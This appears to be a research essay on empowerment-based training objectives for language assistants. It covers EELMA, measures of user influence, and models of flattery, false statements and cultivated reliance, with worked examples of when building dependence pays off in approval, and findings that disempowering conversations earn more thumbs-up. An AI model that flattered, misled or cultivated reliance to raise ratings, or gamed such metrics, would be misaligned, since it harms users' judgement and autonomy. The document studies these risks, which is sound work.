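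*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested highlighting parts of suggested code with 30 programmers. Highlighting the tokens to which the model had assigned the lowest probability was no better than no highlighting. Highlighting the tokens that other programmers had tended to edit made people faster. In one example, the probability-based highlights marked a function name that was hard to predict but harmless, while the edit-based highlights marked a 1 that should have been −1.

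A model may be unsure because the text so far doesn't reveal what the person wants, which only they can settle, or because the next step is difficult. In the second case, more computation could replace a decision by the person. He and colleagues made their models pause at uncertain tokens and compare how several alternatives would continue, which raised the share of problems solved by up to 20.9 percentage points. Empower treats both kinds of uncertainty alike, so it leaves the person the difficult steps, including ones they might most want help with, along with the choices only they can make.

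An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by comparing two assistants that make the same number of suggestions, of the same length. One would stop before the tokens hardest to predict, and the other before the tokens that most change what the finished program does. If influence is what people value, they should prefer the second.

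## What would count as the person's actions and outcomes in a conversation?

A conversation has no ready-made list of actions and outcomes, unlike a grid world, where the person's actions are moves and the outcomes are positions. Ellis and colleagues, who trained an assistant to suggest code, treated the person's next piece of text as the action and the text after it as the outcome. A designer of a general language assistant could define them differently, and the definitions largely determine what the training signal rewards.

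Suppose someone asks an assistant whether to leave their job. They type a few messages, read the replies, learn something about notice periods and pensions, and a few weeks later either resign or stay. Any of these events could count as an action or an outcome.

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, give a general form for the choice by treating dialogue as a control process. The person's inputs u and the model's earlier replies x produce the next reply, and a "readout map" h turns that reply into the quantity of interest:

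$$x_t = f(U_{t-1},\,X_{t-1}), \qquad y_t = h(x_t).$$

Here f is the model, and U and X are the full lists of inputs and replies up to the previous turn. The readout could be a reply's length, its formality or, in this case, whether it recommends leaving. Cheng and colleagues make the designer responsible for choosing h, and their guarantees hold only for that choice. The same form could cover what happens after the chat if x included what the person knows and does, but then the model alone would no longer determine the next state.

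### Three possible actions and three possible outcomes

| Person's action | Outcome | Data | What a high score would reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next word | Later text | Chat logs | Unpredictable wording that later text reflects |
| Next word | Knowledge | Chats with questionnaires before and after | Single words that change what the person learns, such as the name of a pension scheme |
| Next word | Events in their life | Chats with follow-up surveys | Very little, unless one word triggers something, such as "yes" to sending a resignation letter |
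| Next message | Later text | Chat logs | Replies that vary with the message, including its style |
| Next message | Knowledge | Chats with questionnaires before and after | Teaching people different things depending on what they ask |
| Next message | Events in their life | Chats with follow-up surveys | Conversations after which different requests lead to different lives |
| Decision after the chat | Later text | Chat histories of people who return | Later chats that differ according to whether the person resigned |
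| Decision after the chat | Knowledge | Repeated surveys | Choices that lead people to learn different things |
| Decision after the chat | Events in their life | Follow-up surveys | Situations in which leaving and staying are both open and have distinct, reliable results |

Good help would score poorly on some of these measures. With knowledge as the outcome, an assistant scores zero if it gives everyone the same thorough briefing on resigning, because what people learn doesn't depend on what they ask. The last pairing is closest to what someone in this position cares about, but it is also where the assistant's words have the least direct effect.

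There is less data on things further removed from the text of a conversation. *Intent Speaks Louder* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) took 444,635 training examples of people's messages from a single public collection of chats. Data on what people think afterwards come from trials. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) analyses one in which people reflected on their careers, either with an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o or in a journal. The platform logged every message to the agent, and participants answered questionnaires about their career identity before, afterwards and a month later. Those who talked to the agent ended up less committed to their career plans. They could have noticed better options or lost confidence in a good plan. Effective empowerment is higher for undecided people, so it could rise in either case.

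*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) is the closest match for events in people's lives. In this trial, 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Two to three weeks later, 64.8% of those who had discussed careers reported that they had followed its advice. The people who received advice had no lasting gain in well-being over a group who had chatted about hobbies. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured a real decision, a donation, which did not vary with whether people had discussed it with an AI, another person or nobody.

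If one conversation changes outcomes only slightly, a signal based on outcomes needs very large samples. Suppose 50% of people who talk to one assistant have a job they are happy with a year later, compared with 52% of those who talk to a better one. A trial would need nearly 10,000 people with each assistant to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Even plenty of data would not give a direct measure of the person's influence. The mutual information I(a; s⁺ | s) measures influence only if the state s includes everything that affects both the action and what follows. It does in a grid, but in a conversation the person's intentions affect both what they type and what they do later, and the transcript shows only part of those intentions. Suppose half of the people who ask about leaving have already decided to resign, the rest have decided to stay, and the first message shows which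 group a person is in with 90% accuracy. What they type has no effect on what they do, yet the message carries 0.53 bits of information about whether they resign. Randomising the assistant's replies would not solve this, because it measures the assistant's influence on the person.

### How EELMA estimates influence from text

In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (released in 2025 and presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026), Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner describe their method, EELMA, as the first empowerment estimator for agents that work in text. EELMA uses recordings of a language agent, a model that acts over many turns, for instance by clicking through a website. At each step, the agent reads an observation o and writes an action a. EELMA then samples a later observation o₊ from the same recording, drawing the number of steps ahead from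 a geometric distribution, as ESR does.

A pretrained text encoder, which training adjusts slightly, turns each text into a list of numbers. A small network compresses each list to 32 numbers, written z below. Two more networks, φ and ψ, then produce the scores:

$$\hat{\mathcal{E}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(z_o,z_a)^\top\psi(z_{o_+}) - \phi(z_o)^\top\psi(z_{o_+})\big].$$

As in ESR, the difference between the two scores measures how much the action helps predict the later observation. EELMA learns the scores from batches of 256 and averages the difference over all recordings to evaluate an agent, whereas ESR uses the difference as a reward at each step.

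EELMA leaves out the second half of ESR's loss, which kept arbitrary constants from distorting the scores. Song and colleagues expect these constants to disappear as the number of decoys grows, but adding a constant to the scores leaves the loss unchanged for any number of decoys. Evidence that the estimates are accurate therefore has to come from tests.

The first tests used two games described in text. In one, an agent moved around a small grid with boxes. In the other, the Tower of Hanoi, it moved four disks between three rods without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. These games have few enough states to count how often each action led to each later state, and EELMA's estimates for individual states correlated with the count-based values at 0.80 to 0.94. Agents that reasoned in writing before each move had far more empowerment than those that didn't (0.19 bits against 0.01 in the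 grid), and they also earned more reward.

The researchers then had a small language model reword every observation, so that "agent is located at x=2, y=1" might become "agent stands at x,y=2,1". Counting fails because it treats each wording as a new state. In the grid, where the true value was 0.134 bits, counting gave 0.011 and EELMA gave 0.155. In the Tower of Hanoi, EELMA's estimate fell to 0.025 bits, while the true value was 0.295. Yet the main results list a typical error of only 0.127 bits for individual states in this condition. An average estimate that is 0.27 bits too low is hard to reconcile with such a small error, unless the two figures weight the states differently.

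The more realistic tests used WebArena, a set of tasks on websites modelled on real ones, and τ-bench, in which an agent serves airline or retail customers. On three of the four WebArena sites, empowerment had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.94 with discounted reward, although each site had only four models. The shopping site showed no clear relationship, perhaps because the difficulty lay in reasoning about prices. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was 0.39, compared with at most 0.16 for simpler measures of varied behaviour.

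Discounted reward also favours speed. On the copy of Reddit, OpenAI's o3 completed 17% of tasks and GPT-4o 14%, but o3 took longer, and its empowerment was 0.39 bits, compared with 0.71 for GPT-4o. An open model, Qwen2.5-32B, had about the same empowerment there as o3 despite doing poorly at the tasks, because it went to outside websites in 40% of its attempts. In the retail tasks, the smallest models had the highest empowerment because they made many kinds of invalid request and received many kinds of error message, so their actions carried a lot of information about what they would read next.

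EELMA can also identify when an agent gains access to something. When the researchers removed automatic login from one site, typing a correct password scored 0.15 bits and typing a wrong one scored −0.11. True mutual information cannot be negative, so the negative score gives some idea of the estimation error.

### Measuring the user instead of the agent

All these figures describe the language agent's own empowerment. A customer-service agent that can cancel and rebook flights is highly empowered, whether or not the customer has any say. In the job case, an assistant with access to someone's email would gain empowerment by being able to send the resignation letter. A designer who trained an assistant to raise its EELMA score, as the score is currently defined, would be training it to seek influence for itself.

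To measure the person's empowerment, the designer would treat the person's messages as the actions. The outcome could no longer be the whole transcript, because that contains the messages themselves, and any message perfectly predicts its own presence. If the outcome were only the assistant's replies, the assistant could maximize the measure by repeating whatever the person typed. With 1,000 equally likely messages, an assistant that echoes each one gives the person about 10 bits of influence over its replies without helping them with their job.

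Mutual information between instructions and replies can still be a useful training signal if someone chooses the instructions carefully. In *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information*, Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues (2024) trained a model to increase the mutual information between written principles and its replies to a given question. On dialogue and summarisation tasks, judges preferred the trained model's replies over the original model's 66% to 77% of the time. A model wrote the principles for this purpose, so they differed in how a reply ought to read, whereas nobody curates the messages people send to an assistant in this way.

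A score based on replies would also measure the person's control over the assistant, which Salge and Polani wanted robots to maximise so that they would obey. Cheng and colleagues studied a version of this control by asking models for stories at a given level of formality, then correcting them from a fixed template. Without examples, none of three small models could cover the whole range of formality within five turns from at least 90% of opening contexts. With five examples, two could. Covering the range did not ensure that people got the level they asked for. A larger model, with 14 billion parameters and no examples, missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. The average miss would be about 0.33 if the request had no effect.

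Reversing the measure would not make it depend on how good the options are. In an example from Song and colleagues, one strong job offer can be worth more in a salary negotiation than several poor ones.

### Bits that come from wording

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) points out that uncertainty about a model's next words mixes uncertainty about what it means with uncertainty about how to phrase it. The same is true of people's messages. If M is what a message means, W is how the person words it and Y is the outcome, then

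$$I(M,W;Y) = I(M;Y) + I(W;Y\mid M).$$

Suppose someone writes that they want to leave their job or stay in it, with equal probability, using one of 16 equally likely phrasings. One assistant gives suitable advice for each wish and ignores the phrasing, so the message carries 1 bit of information about the reply. Another gives everyone the same advice but matches their phrasing, so the message carries 4 bits. An assistant trained to maximize this information would learn to copy people's style before it learned to answer their question. Most people would want the reverse, since advice about resigning shouldn't depend on whether they wrote "my boss" or "my manager".

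EELMA's success with reworded observations in the grid does not solve this. The rewording there was random and unrelated to the agent's actions, so it didn't help identify the matching future, and training encouraged the networks to ignore it. But a person's wording often persists. If they write "my boss" now, "boss" is more likely to appear ten messages later. The networks can use the word to pick out the right conversation, so contrastive training retains lasting details like this even when they are trivial.

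Empowerment in its original sense solves only part of the problem, because it merges actions only when they lead to the same outcome, like the two doors to one room. In an example from *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012), 99 of an agent's 100 actions have the same effect, so its empowerment is 1 bit. But if 100 phrasings lead to 100 slightly different transcripts, each transcript counts as a separate outcome, and empowerment is 6.6 bits.

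### Deciding which differences count

One repair is to group outcomes by meaning before measuring anything. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) does this for a model's answers to a question. It samples several answers, adds up the probabilities of those that mean the same, and takes the entropy over the groups:

$$SE(x) = -\sum_c p(c\mid x)\log p(c\mid x), \qquad p(c\mid x) = \sum_{s\in c} p(s\mid x).$$

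To measure influence, a designer would take the entropy over groups of answers and subtract the entropy that remains once the person's message is known. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) puts two answers in the same group if a second model gives a probability above 0.5 that each implies the other. This model sometimes misses an implication, which splits a group and inflates the entropy, as *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) reports.

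Even a perfect model of meaning would not identify which differences matter. "She resigned by email" and "she resigned in person" mean different things, so they would form separate groups, although the difference rarely matters. Suppose a user has eight equally likely futures: five ways of leaving a job, two ways of staying and one part-time arrangement. Counted separately, these futures have an entropy of 3 bits. Grouped as leaving, staying and going part-time, they have 1.3 bits. If part-time work counts as staying, they have 0.95 bits, and an assistant gets no credit for making it possible to go part-time instead of staying full-time, even though that might be the most important difference to a parent of young children.

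Designers also have a practical reason to use few groups. To be 95% sure of seeing every group that comes up with probability p or more, Cheng and colleagues show that it is enough to sample

$$m \ge \max\!\left(N,\ \frac{\log(0.05/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right)$$

conversations, where N is the number of groups. With three groups and p = 5%, that is 80 conversations. With 1,000 groups and p = 0.1%, it is about 9,900. A cheap estimate therefore requires someone to decide in advance which distinctions to drop.

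A designer can also define the categories by hand. Wang and colleagues sort people's messages into six types by what they do in the conversation, such as starting a new task, supplying information or correcting the assistant. This removes differences of phrasing, and since 81% of messages fall into two of the types, a message's type can carry at most 1.9 bits. But the scheme can also remove a difference that is central to the conversation. If the assistant asks what the person wants to do about their job, "I want to leave" and "I want to stay" get the same label because both supply information.

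The designer could instead list goals, such as a better-paid job, shorter hours or retraining, and score the person's chance of attaining each. The result would depend on who wrote the list and how finely they divided it, as with the power measures of Heitzig and Potham. The designer would also need to estimate this person's chance of succeeding at retraining if they tried, but the records cover only people who chose to try.

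Simulated users would help with such what-if questions. A program can return to the same point in a conversation, give the simulated person a different message and see what follows. Because the designer chooses the message, hidden intentions no longer distort the estimate. The simulator by Wang and colleagues takes the type of message as an instruction and follows it 86.6% of the time. From the same point in a conversation, it could produce at least four of the six types in 91.7% of cases. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026) gives each simulated person an explicit inner state and updates it after the assistant's replies. It is meant for training assistants, but a designer could also use that state as the outcome, for example by checking whether the simulated person now knows their notice period. The score would then depend on a language model's prediction of what people learn.

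Simulated people still differ noticeably from real ones. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people take the customer's place in 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. On a 100-point index of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably more lifelike. The simulators were too uniform in style, so an estimate based on them would understate how many bits come from wording. They gave most of their information at the start, which makes later messages seem less influential than they are. They also tended to change course quietly after the agent made a mistake, whereas people objected. If someone asks about going part-time and the assistant drafts a resignation letter, what matters is whether the person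 can get the assistant to change direction. A simulated person who accepts the letter never tests this.

The designer must also give each simulated person wants, because without them the program has no basis for predicting whether that person would resign. An average over many simulated people is therefore an average over the wants the designer chose, much as POWER averages over a chosen distribution of reward functions. If most of them care mainly about pay, they will mostly ask about pay, and being able to help someone work fewer hours will add little to an assistant's score on effective empowerment, which depends on what people actually do.

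## Would such an objective notice persuasion and growing dependence?

An assistant that only talks can't physically obstruct a person, so after the conversation they can still do everything they could do before. But what they read may change what they choose. It isn't obvious that a measure of empowerment would detect that change, or a change in how often they choose for themselves.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) explains that persuasion can work through reasons a person is able to evaluate, while manipulation often works covertly, by exploiting weaknesses in how people judge. A training signal for a language assistant should favour giving reasons.

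### Advice, flattery and a false statement

Suppose the person who asked about leaving their job now has offers from two firms, one with shorter hours and the other with better pay. They want shorter hours and can accept either offer, but their first impression of which firm offers which is wrong. They aren't sure of it, so without help they would accept the right offer 40% of the time. Assume the figure would be the same if they wanted better pay.

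One assistant explains the two contracts, which raises the person's chance of choosing correctly to 95%. Another praises the person's judgement, which makes them more confident in their first impression and lowers the chance to 20%. A third falsely says that the contracts confirm the first impression, which lowers the chance to 5%. The table gives the resulting scores. Scores for attainable goals use Heitzig and Potham's formula with ζ = 2 and no discounting.

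| What the assistant does | Empowerment | Effective empowerment | Attainable goals | Chance of the right offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 1 bit | 0.97 bits | −1.64 bits | 40% |
| Gives sound advice | 1 bit | 0.29 bits | 0.85 bits | 95% |
| Flatters | 1 bit | 0.72 bits | −3.64 bits | 20% |
| Makes a false statement | 1 bit | 0.29 bits | −7.64 bits | 5% |

Empowerment in its original sense, the channel capacity, is the same in every row because both offers remain open. Effective empowerment equals the entropy of the person's choice, since each offer reliably leads to a different job. It is highest when nobody helps, and sound advice and the lie lower it by the same amount. An assistant trained to raise it would therefore say nothing. If it had to speak, it would flatter, but only because flattery sways the person's choice less than the lie does in this example.

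Sound advice scores badly because it makes people's choices predictable, and a predictable choice carries little information. People who have already made up their minds score badly for the same reason. Pooling the data doesn't help much. If half the people in the sample wanted shorter hours and half wanted better pay, the pooled estimate would be 1 bit in all four cases, so giving sound advice would neither lower nor raise the assistant's score.

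The false statement works like the hallway with swapped signs, so goal revelation can't detect it. Goal revelation is 0.71 bits after both sound advice and the lie. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest monitoring deployed systems by comparing how often people attain the goal they were pursuing with how often they would by chance. This would separate the two cases, because people attain their goal 95% of the time after sound advice and 5% after the lie, compared with 50% by chance. Someone would have to record what each person was pursuing. The researchers also warn against using the result as a training signal, because rewarding a system on its own measurement corrupts the measurement.

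Only the attainable-goals score ranks the four cases correctly. To calculate it, the assistant must model what people believe and how its words change those beliefs. For example, it must predict that praise will lower the chance of a right choice from 40% to 20%. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) gives some evidence about how such harm can arise. In its experiment, people ranked items for a survival task and then received an assistant's advice. The more of a person's own mistakes the advice repeated, the worse their final ranking tended to be.

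The score also doesn't depend on how the assistant's words influence the person. If the person's first impression had been right, flattery might have raised their chance of success from 60% to 80%, and the score would have risen from −0.47 to 0.36 bits, even though the person would have no better reason for their choice. Heitzig and Potham suggest an extra penalty to discourage the assistant from misleading people about how others will behave, but it would not cover a false statement about a contract.

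None of these scores changes when the assistant changes what the person wants. Suppose an assistant explains the contracts and then talks the person into preferring better pay. The person now accepts the better-paid job with 95% probability, but every number in the row for sound advice stays the same. The attainable-goals score doesn't change because it counts both goals, whichever one the person holds.

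### Making reliance part of the model

Persuasion may also build up over many conversations. Researchers usually measure reliance by asking people for an answer, showing them advice and letting them revise. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two common measures. The switch fraction is how often people abandon their first answer for the advised one. The weight of advice is what fraction of the way they move towards the advised answer. Someone who answers 40, is advised 60 and settles on 55 has moved three-quarters of the way. High reliance isn't bad in itself. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) cites a definition that calls reliance appropriate when people can tell correct advice from incorrect and act accordingly.

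Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, asks what happens when the assistant's own messages change how much people rely on it. He is responding to the idea that an AI that can only give advice is safe because people are free to ignore it. In his example, someone asks for driving directions, finds they are usually right, and stops checking them. A year later, the person can't reconstruct the route alone. Their goals haven't changed, but they have lost the habit of overruling the advice.

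In the model, ε is the fraction of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. The next state x′ comes from a mixture:

$$x' \sim (1-\varepsilon)\,T_0(\cdot\mid x) + \varepsilon\,D(\cdot\mid x,m).$$

T₀ describes what happens when the person takes their own course, and D what happens when they do as the message m directs. Reliance itself then changes:

$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta(m_t)\,(1-\varepsilon_t).$$

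Here η is how strongly a message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. Oberman associates a high η with engaging or flattering messages. The factor 1 − ε slows growth as less independent behaviour remains. With η = 0.1 and no fading, reliance goes from 0 to 10%, 19% and 27% over three messages. If 5% of existing reliance fades with each message, it levels off at two-thirds.

A person's power, in this model, is what they can guarantee for themselves whatever the assistant says:

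$$\text{guaranteed value} = \max_{\pi}\,\min_{\sigma}\,V_\varepsilon(\pi,\sigma).$$

The person picks a policy π, the assistant picks the messages σ that are worst for the person, and V is the total discounted value according to the person's utility u. Reliance stays fixed at ε for this calculation. Oberman uses the worst case because he follows the republican tradition in political philosophy, in which a person is unfree if someone else could interfere with them at will, even if nobody ever does.

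In his smallest example, the person chooses each round between a hard task that they value at 1 and an easy one that they value at 0. Left alone, they always do the hard task. If the assistant recommends the easy task, they do the hard one only when they don't follow the advice, so they can guarantee themselves 1 − ε per round.

The same example shows how the other measures respond to growing reliance. In the table, the person always intends to do the hard task and the assistant always recommends the easy one. The results depend on whether the person's "action" is defined as what they intended to do or what they ended up doing. Logs usually contain only what they ended up doing.

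| Reliance | Guaranteed value | Empowerment, from intentions | Empowerment, from recorded actions | Effective empowerment, from recorded actions | Attainable goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.76 bits | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.86 bits |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.32 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.32 bits |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.05 bits | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.01 bits |

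Empowerment falls as reliance grows if it is measured from the person's intentions. If it is measured from their recorded actions, it stays at 1 bit, because the person still completes whichever task they end up doing. Effective empowerment even rises with reliance until the person follows the advice half the time, because it becomes harder to predict whether they will follow their own plan or the assistant's. Training an assistant to increase effective empowerment on logs of these actions would therefore reward it for building reliance up to that point.

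Suppose the assistant is kind and always recommends what the person already intends. Empowerment from intentions and the attainable-goals score both stay at 1 bit at every level of reliance, since the person always does what they intended. The guaranteed value still falls to 1 − ε, which reflects Oberman's point that the person could not resist if the kindness stopped. Heitzig and Potham propose adjusting their own measure to similar effect, by having the assistant assume that it might, at some small rate, start acting at random or even against people's power. At 50% reliance, the attainable-goals score would be 0.17 bits with a random assistant and −1 bit with a hostile one, so dependence would count against the assistant.

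Oberman proves that relying more on an assistant never increases what a person can guarantee, whatever they value, provided the assistant can recommend anything the person might have done anyway. Even slight reliance can cause large losses if mistakes are permanent. With 5% reliance and a discount factor of 0.9, a person may lose 31% of their total value if one bad piece of advice can permanently move them into a worthless state. He decided against measuring such losses in empowerment because a loss in bits doesn't measure what people can still attain by their own standards.

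### When it pays to build reliance

The assistant in the model earns approval, such as a user's rating, in every round. A plain, helpful answer earns the most for its content and doesn't affect reliance. A message that cultivates reliance is slightly less useful and earns c less. But Oberman assumes that people who already defer to an assistant second-guess it less and rate the same answer higher, so approval also includes a bonus of αε.

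Cultivation is therefore an investment. One such message costs c now and raises reliance by η(1 − ε). If reliance doesn't fade, approval is higher by αη(1 − ε) in every later round. With discount factor γ, the message pays for itself when

$$\alpha\,\eta\,(1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} > c.$$

For a person who doesn't yet rely on the assistant, this means γ must exceed c/(αη + c). In the main example, α is 1, c is 0.1 and η is 0.01, so the threshold is about 0.909. At γ = 0.95, the first cultivating message adds 0.19 of later approval, which exceeds c. Each further message raises reliance by less, so the assistant stops when reliance reaches about 47%. A more patient assistant, with γ = 0.99, stops at about 90%.

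The calculation changes if something resets reliance to zero at the end of each session. In a session of τ rounds, a message in the first round can raise approval only in the τ − 1 rounds that follow, which is worth

$$0.01\times\big(0.95+0.95^2+\dots+0.95^{\tau-1}\big) = 0.19\,\big(1-0.95^{\tau-1}\big).$$

This comes to 0.097 for 15 rounds, just under the cost, and 0.102 for 16 rounds, just over it. The assistant's best policy is therefore to cultivate in 16-round sessions but never in 15-round ones.

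| Length of session | Later approval from one message in round 1 | Cultivating messages sent | Highest reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 rounds | 0.097 | 0 | 0% |
| 16 rounds | 0.102 | 1 | 1% |
| 30 rounds | 0.147 | 12 | 11% |
| No end | 0.19 | 64 | 47% |

The switch at 16 rounds is sharp, but the assistant sends only one cultivating message, which raises reliance to 1%. The danger is in long relationships, where the same approval reward supports dozens of such messages. The result is also sensitive to how fast reliance fades. If 5% of it faded each round, the threshold for γ would rise to about 0.952, so at γ = 0.95 the assistant would never cultivate reliance, however long the relationship lasted.

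The approval lost by cultivating, c, matters just as much. If c is zero, the threshold for γ falls to zero, and the assistant gains by cultivating in any session of at least two rounds. If people prefer the flattering message to the plain answer, c is negative, and even an assistant that ignores the future will send the flattering message, however short the session.

Oberman also examines external safeguards that developers could impose. A fixed cap on reliance limits how much of the guarantee a person can lose, and frequent enough resets remove the incentive to cultivate reliance, but neither undoes harm that has already happened.

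An assistant rewarded for the guaranteed value instead of approval would have no reason to cultivate reliance, because reliance never raises that value. Oberman uses the guaranteed value to measure losses and doesn't propose it as a reward. As a reward it would be severe, since it would count well-placed trust in a good adviser as a loss. It would also require estimating what the person would have done without the advice, which a conversation log doesn't show.

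### People who think about the advice

In this model, people either do as the message says or carry on as if they hadn't read it. Oberman points out that this leaves out a common response, using the advice to form a different plan. A driver told to turn left might infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. The explanation of the two contracts similarly helps by improving the person's own judgement, so the model doesn't represent it well. The model also compares people with the best they could have done alone, although many ask for advice because they would otherwise make a mistake.

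For people who do reason from what they read, Oberman shows that the guarantee matches the main model's at zero and total reliance. Whether the guarantee falls steadily in between is an open question.

People who reason about advice can also correct for flattery, so it does lasting damage mainly to those who don't expect it. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) models two users with opposite leanings and an assistant that slants its message towards each user's view. Suppose the users start 2 units apart and give the advice half the weight in their decision. If they expect the slant and subtract it, the advice brings them to within 1 unit of each other. If they each underestimate the slant by 1 unit, they remain 2 units apart.

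Reliance in Oberman's model also grows whether or not the advice is good, an assumption he chose deliberately as a worst case. In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), by contrast, simulated people can answer alone, accept the assistant's answer or check it. They learn from experience when the assistant succeeds, and they watch what their colleagues do. Bad advice can therefore reduce reliance, but a group can also drift into accepting answers unchecked because everyone else seems to.

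A single number for reliance is also a simplification, since someone may trust an assistant completely on spelling and hardly at all on medicine. The model also leaves out two kinds of change. The assistant may alter what people want, so that they no longer act on the original utility u. People may also lose skills they no longer use, which would reduce what they can achieve alone, and resetting reliance would not bring those skills back.

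### Conversations that people rate highly

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyses 1.5 million conversations that real users had with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, during one week in December 2025. The four researchers, two of whom work at Anthropic, call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions go against their values.

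People's values are seldom clear from a transcript, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for each of these problems. For example, reality distortion potential is severe when the assistant confirms a delusion about a government plot. Value judgement distortion potential arises when people hand moral judgements to the assistant, and action distortion potential arises when they hand over decisions that depend on their values. In one pattern, the assistant wrote out full romantic messages with instructions on when to send them, and users came back for the next one.

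One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. Severe potential for reality distortion, the most common kind, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on healthcare and wellness, and less than 1% of those on software development.

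The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had occurred. People had apparently adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations and acted against their values in 0.018%. Some had sent messages the assistant wrote and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because many people who regret following advice never return to say so.

This idea of disempowerment differs from a loss of guaranteed value. Sharma and colleagues don't count deference as harmful in itself, or the loss of a skill such as navigating by the stars once GPS is available. A person who always follows a kind, accurate assistant might not be disempowered by their definition, even though by Oberman's that person could guarantee themselves very little value. Empowerment in bits wouldn't replace their definition either, because it doesn't measure whether a person's beliefs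 are true or their values are their own.

The most important finding for training is that interactions with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average. This was true for all three kinds of potential, in a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Ratings were also above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief. They were well below average when the transcript showed that a user had acted against their values or made a judgement that wasn't their own, probably because the researchers used regret as one sign of such cases.

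These results are consistent with the model's assumption that approval rises with reliance, but they don't test it. The assumption is about how one person's ratings change as they rely more on an assistant, but Sharma and colleagues compared conversations, mostly from different users, and did not track anyone over time. The people who get emphatic agreement may be inclined to give high ratings anyway. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, so nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply.

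The higher ratings might instead mean that people like the messages themselves. In the model, that would make c small or negative, with no need for the bonus α. Short sessions can prevent cultivation when c is positive and the reward comes later through a bonus for reliance, but a negative c rewards cultivation immediately. The low ratings from people who regretted their actions suggest that approval may fall once the consequences of bad advice appear, which the model leaves out. That would weaken the incentive if those people came back to rate the assistant.

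Developers also don't train only on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that scores replies during training, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies and had Claude answer each one 32 times. Choosing the answers that the preference model scored highest did not much change the share that were disempowering. Actual training may therefore reward disempowering replies less than users' ratings suggest, but this preference model did little to discourage them. The researchers conclude that preference models should include empowerment explicitly.

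## What does an empowerment signal add when users can say what they want?

Researchers designed empowerment-based help for assistants that can't ask. In the 2020 grid experiment, the person had no way to tell the assistant where they were going. Someone using a language assistant can type the goal, answer questions about it and object when a reply misses the point. Suppose training then maximises

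$$R_{\text{goal}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{E},$$

where R_goal scores progress towards the stated goal, 𝓔 scores the person's empowerment and λ is its weight. If R_goal covers everything the person cares about, a fully trained assistant can't do better with λ above zero than with λ at zero, and it may do worse, because it will sometimes give up part of what the person wants in exchange for options they don't need. The extra term might still make learning easier, as immediate choice did in the game of tag. Otherwise, it can help only with things the stated goal leaves out.

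### What a request leaves out

A student might write, "Help me with my essay on whether schools should ban phones. It's due tomorrow." The assistant can't tell from this message whether the student has picked a side, will have to defend the essay in class, or hopes to write the next one alone.

People can't always say what they want, even when the assistant asks. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes someone who requests a personal essay in a "unique tone" but can't say which tone. The person realises they want something restrained but revealing only after reading one draft that is too emotional and another that is too distant. People also misjudge what drives their preferences. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026), 50 participants compared pairs of situations in which they might want help with drafting.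 They ranked urgency as the most important factor, but it had almost no effect on their choices, which depended mainly on how much effort the writing would take. Predictions based on their stated priorities were right 57.7% of the time, compared with 61.3% for predictions based on their behaviour.

Goals also change during a conversation. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, turned single requests into conversations in which a simulated user reveals details gradually, revises them and switches tasks, ending with the original request. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 99% of a set of school maths problems when given each problem in full, and 80.5% after six such changes. The drops were smaller on software tasks, where GPT-5.5 fell from 86% to 80% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro from 86% to 84%. Better goal tracking could close these gaps without an empowerment signal.

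Asking users what they want is least reliable when the assistant has influenced their answer. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people and analysed 1,291 sessions in which people wrote about social media while a model suggested text that favoured one side. A topic was much more likely to appear in the final text if a suggestion had raised it, even after the researchers accounted for wording that writers had accepted directly. Writers often read suggestions before they had worked out their own ideas, yet they felt in full control because they could edit everything.

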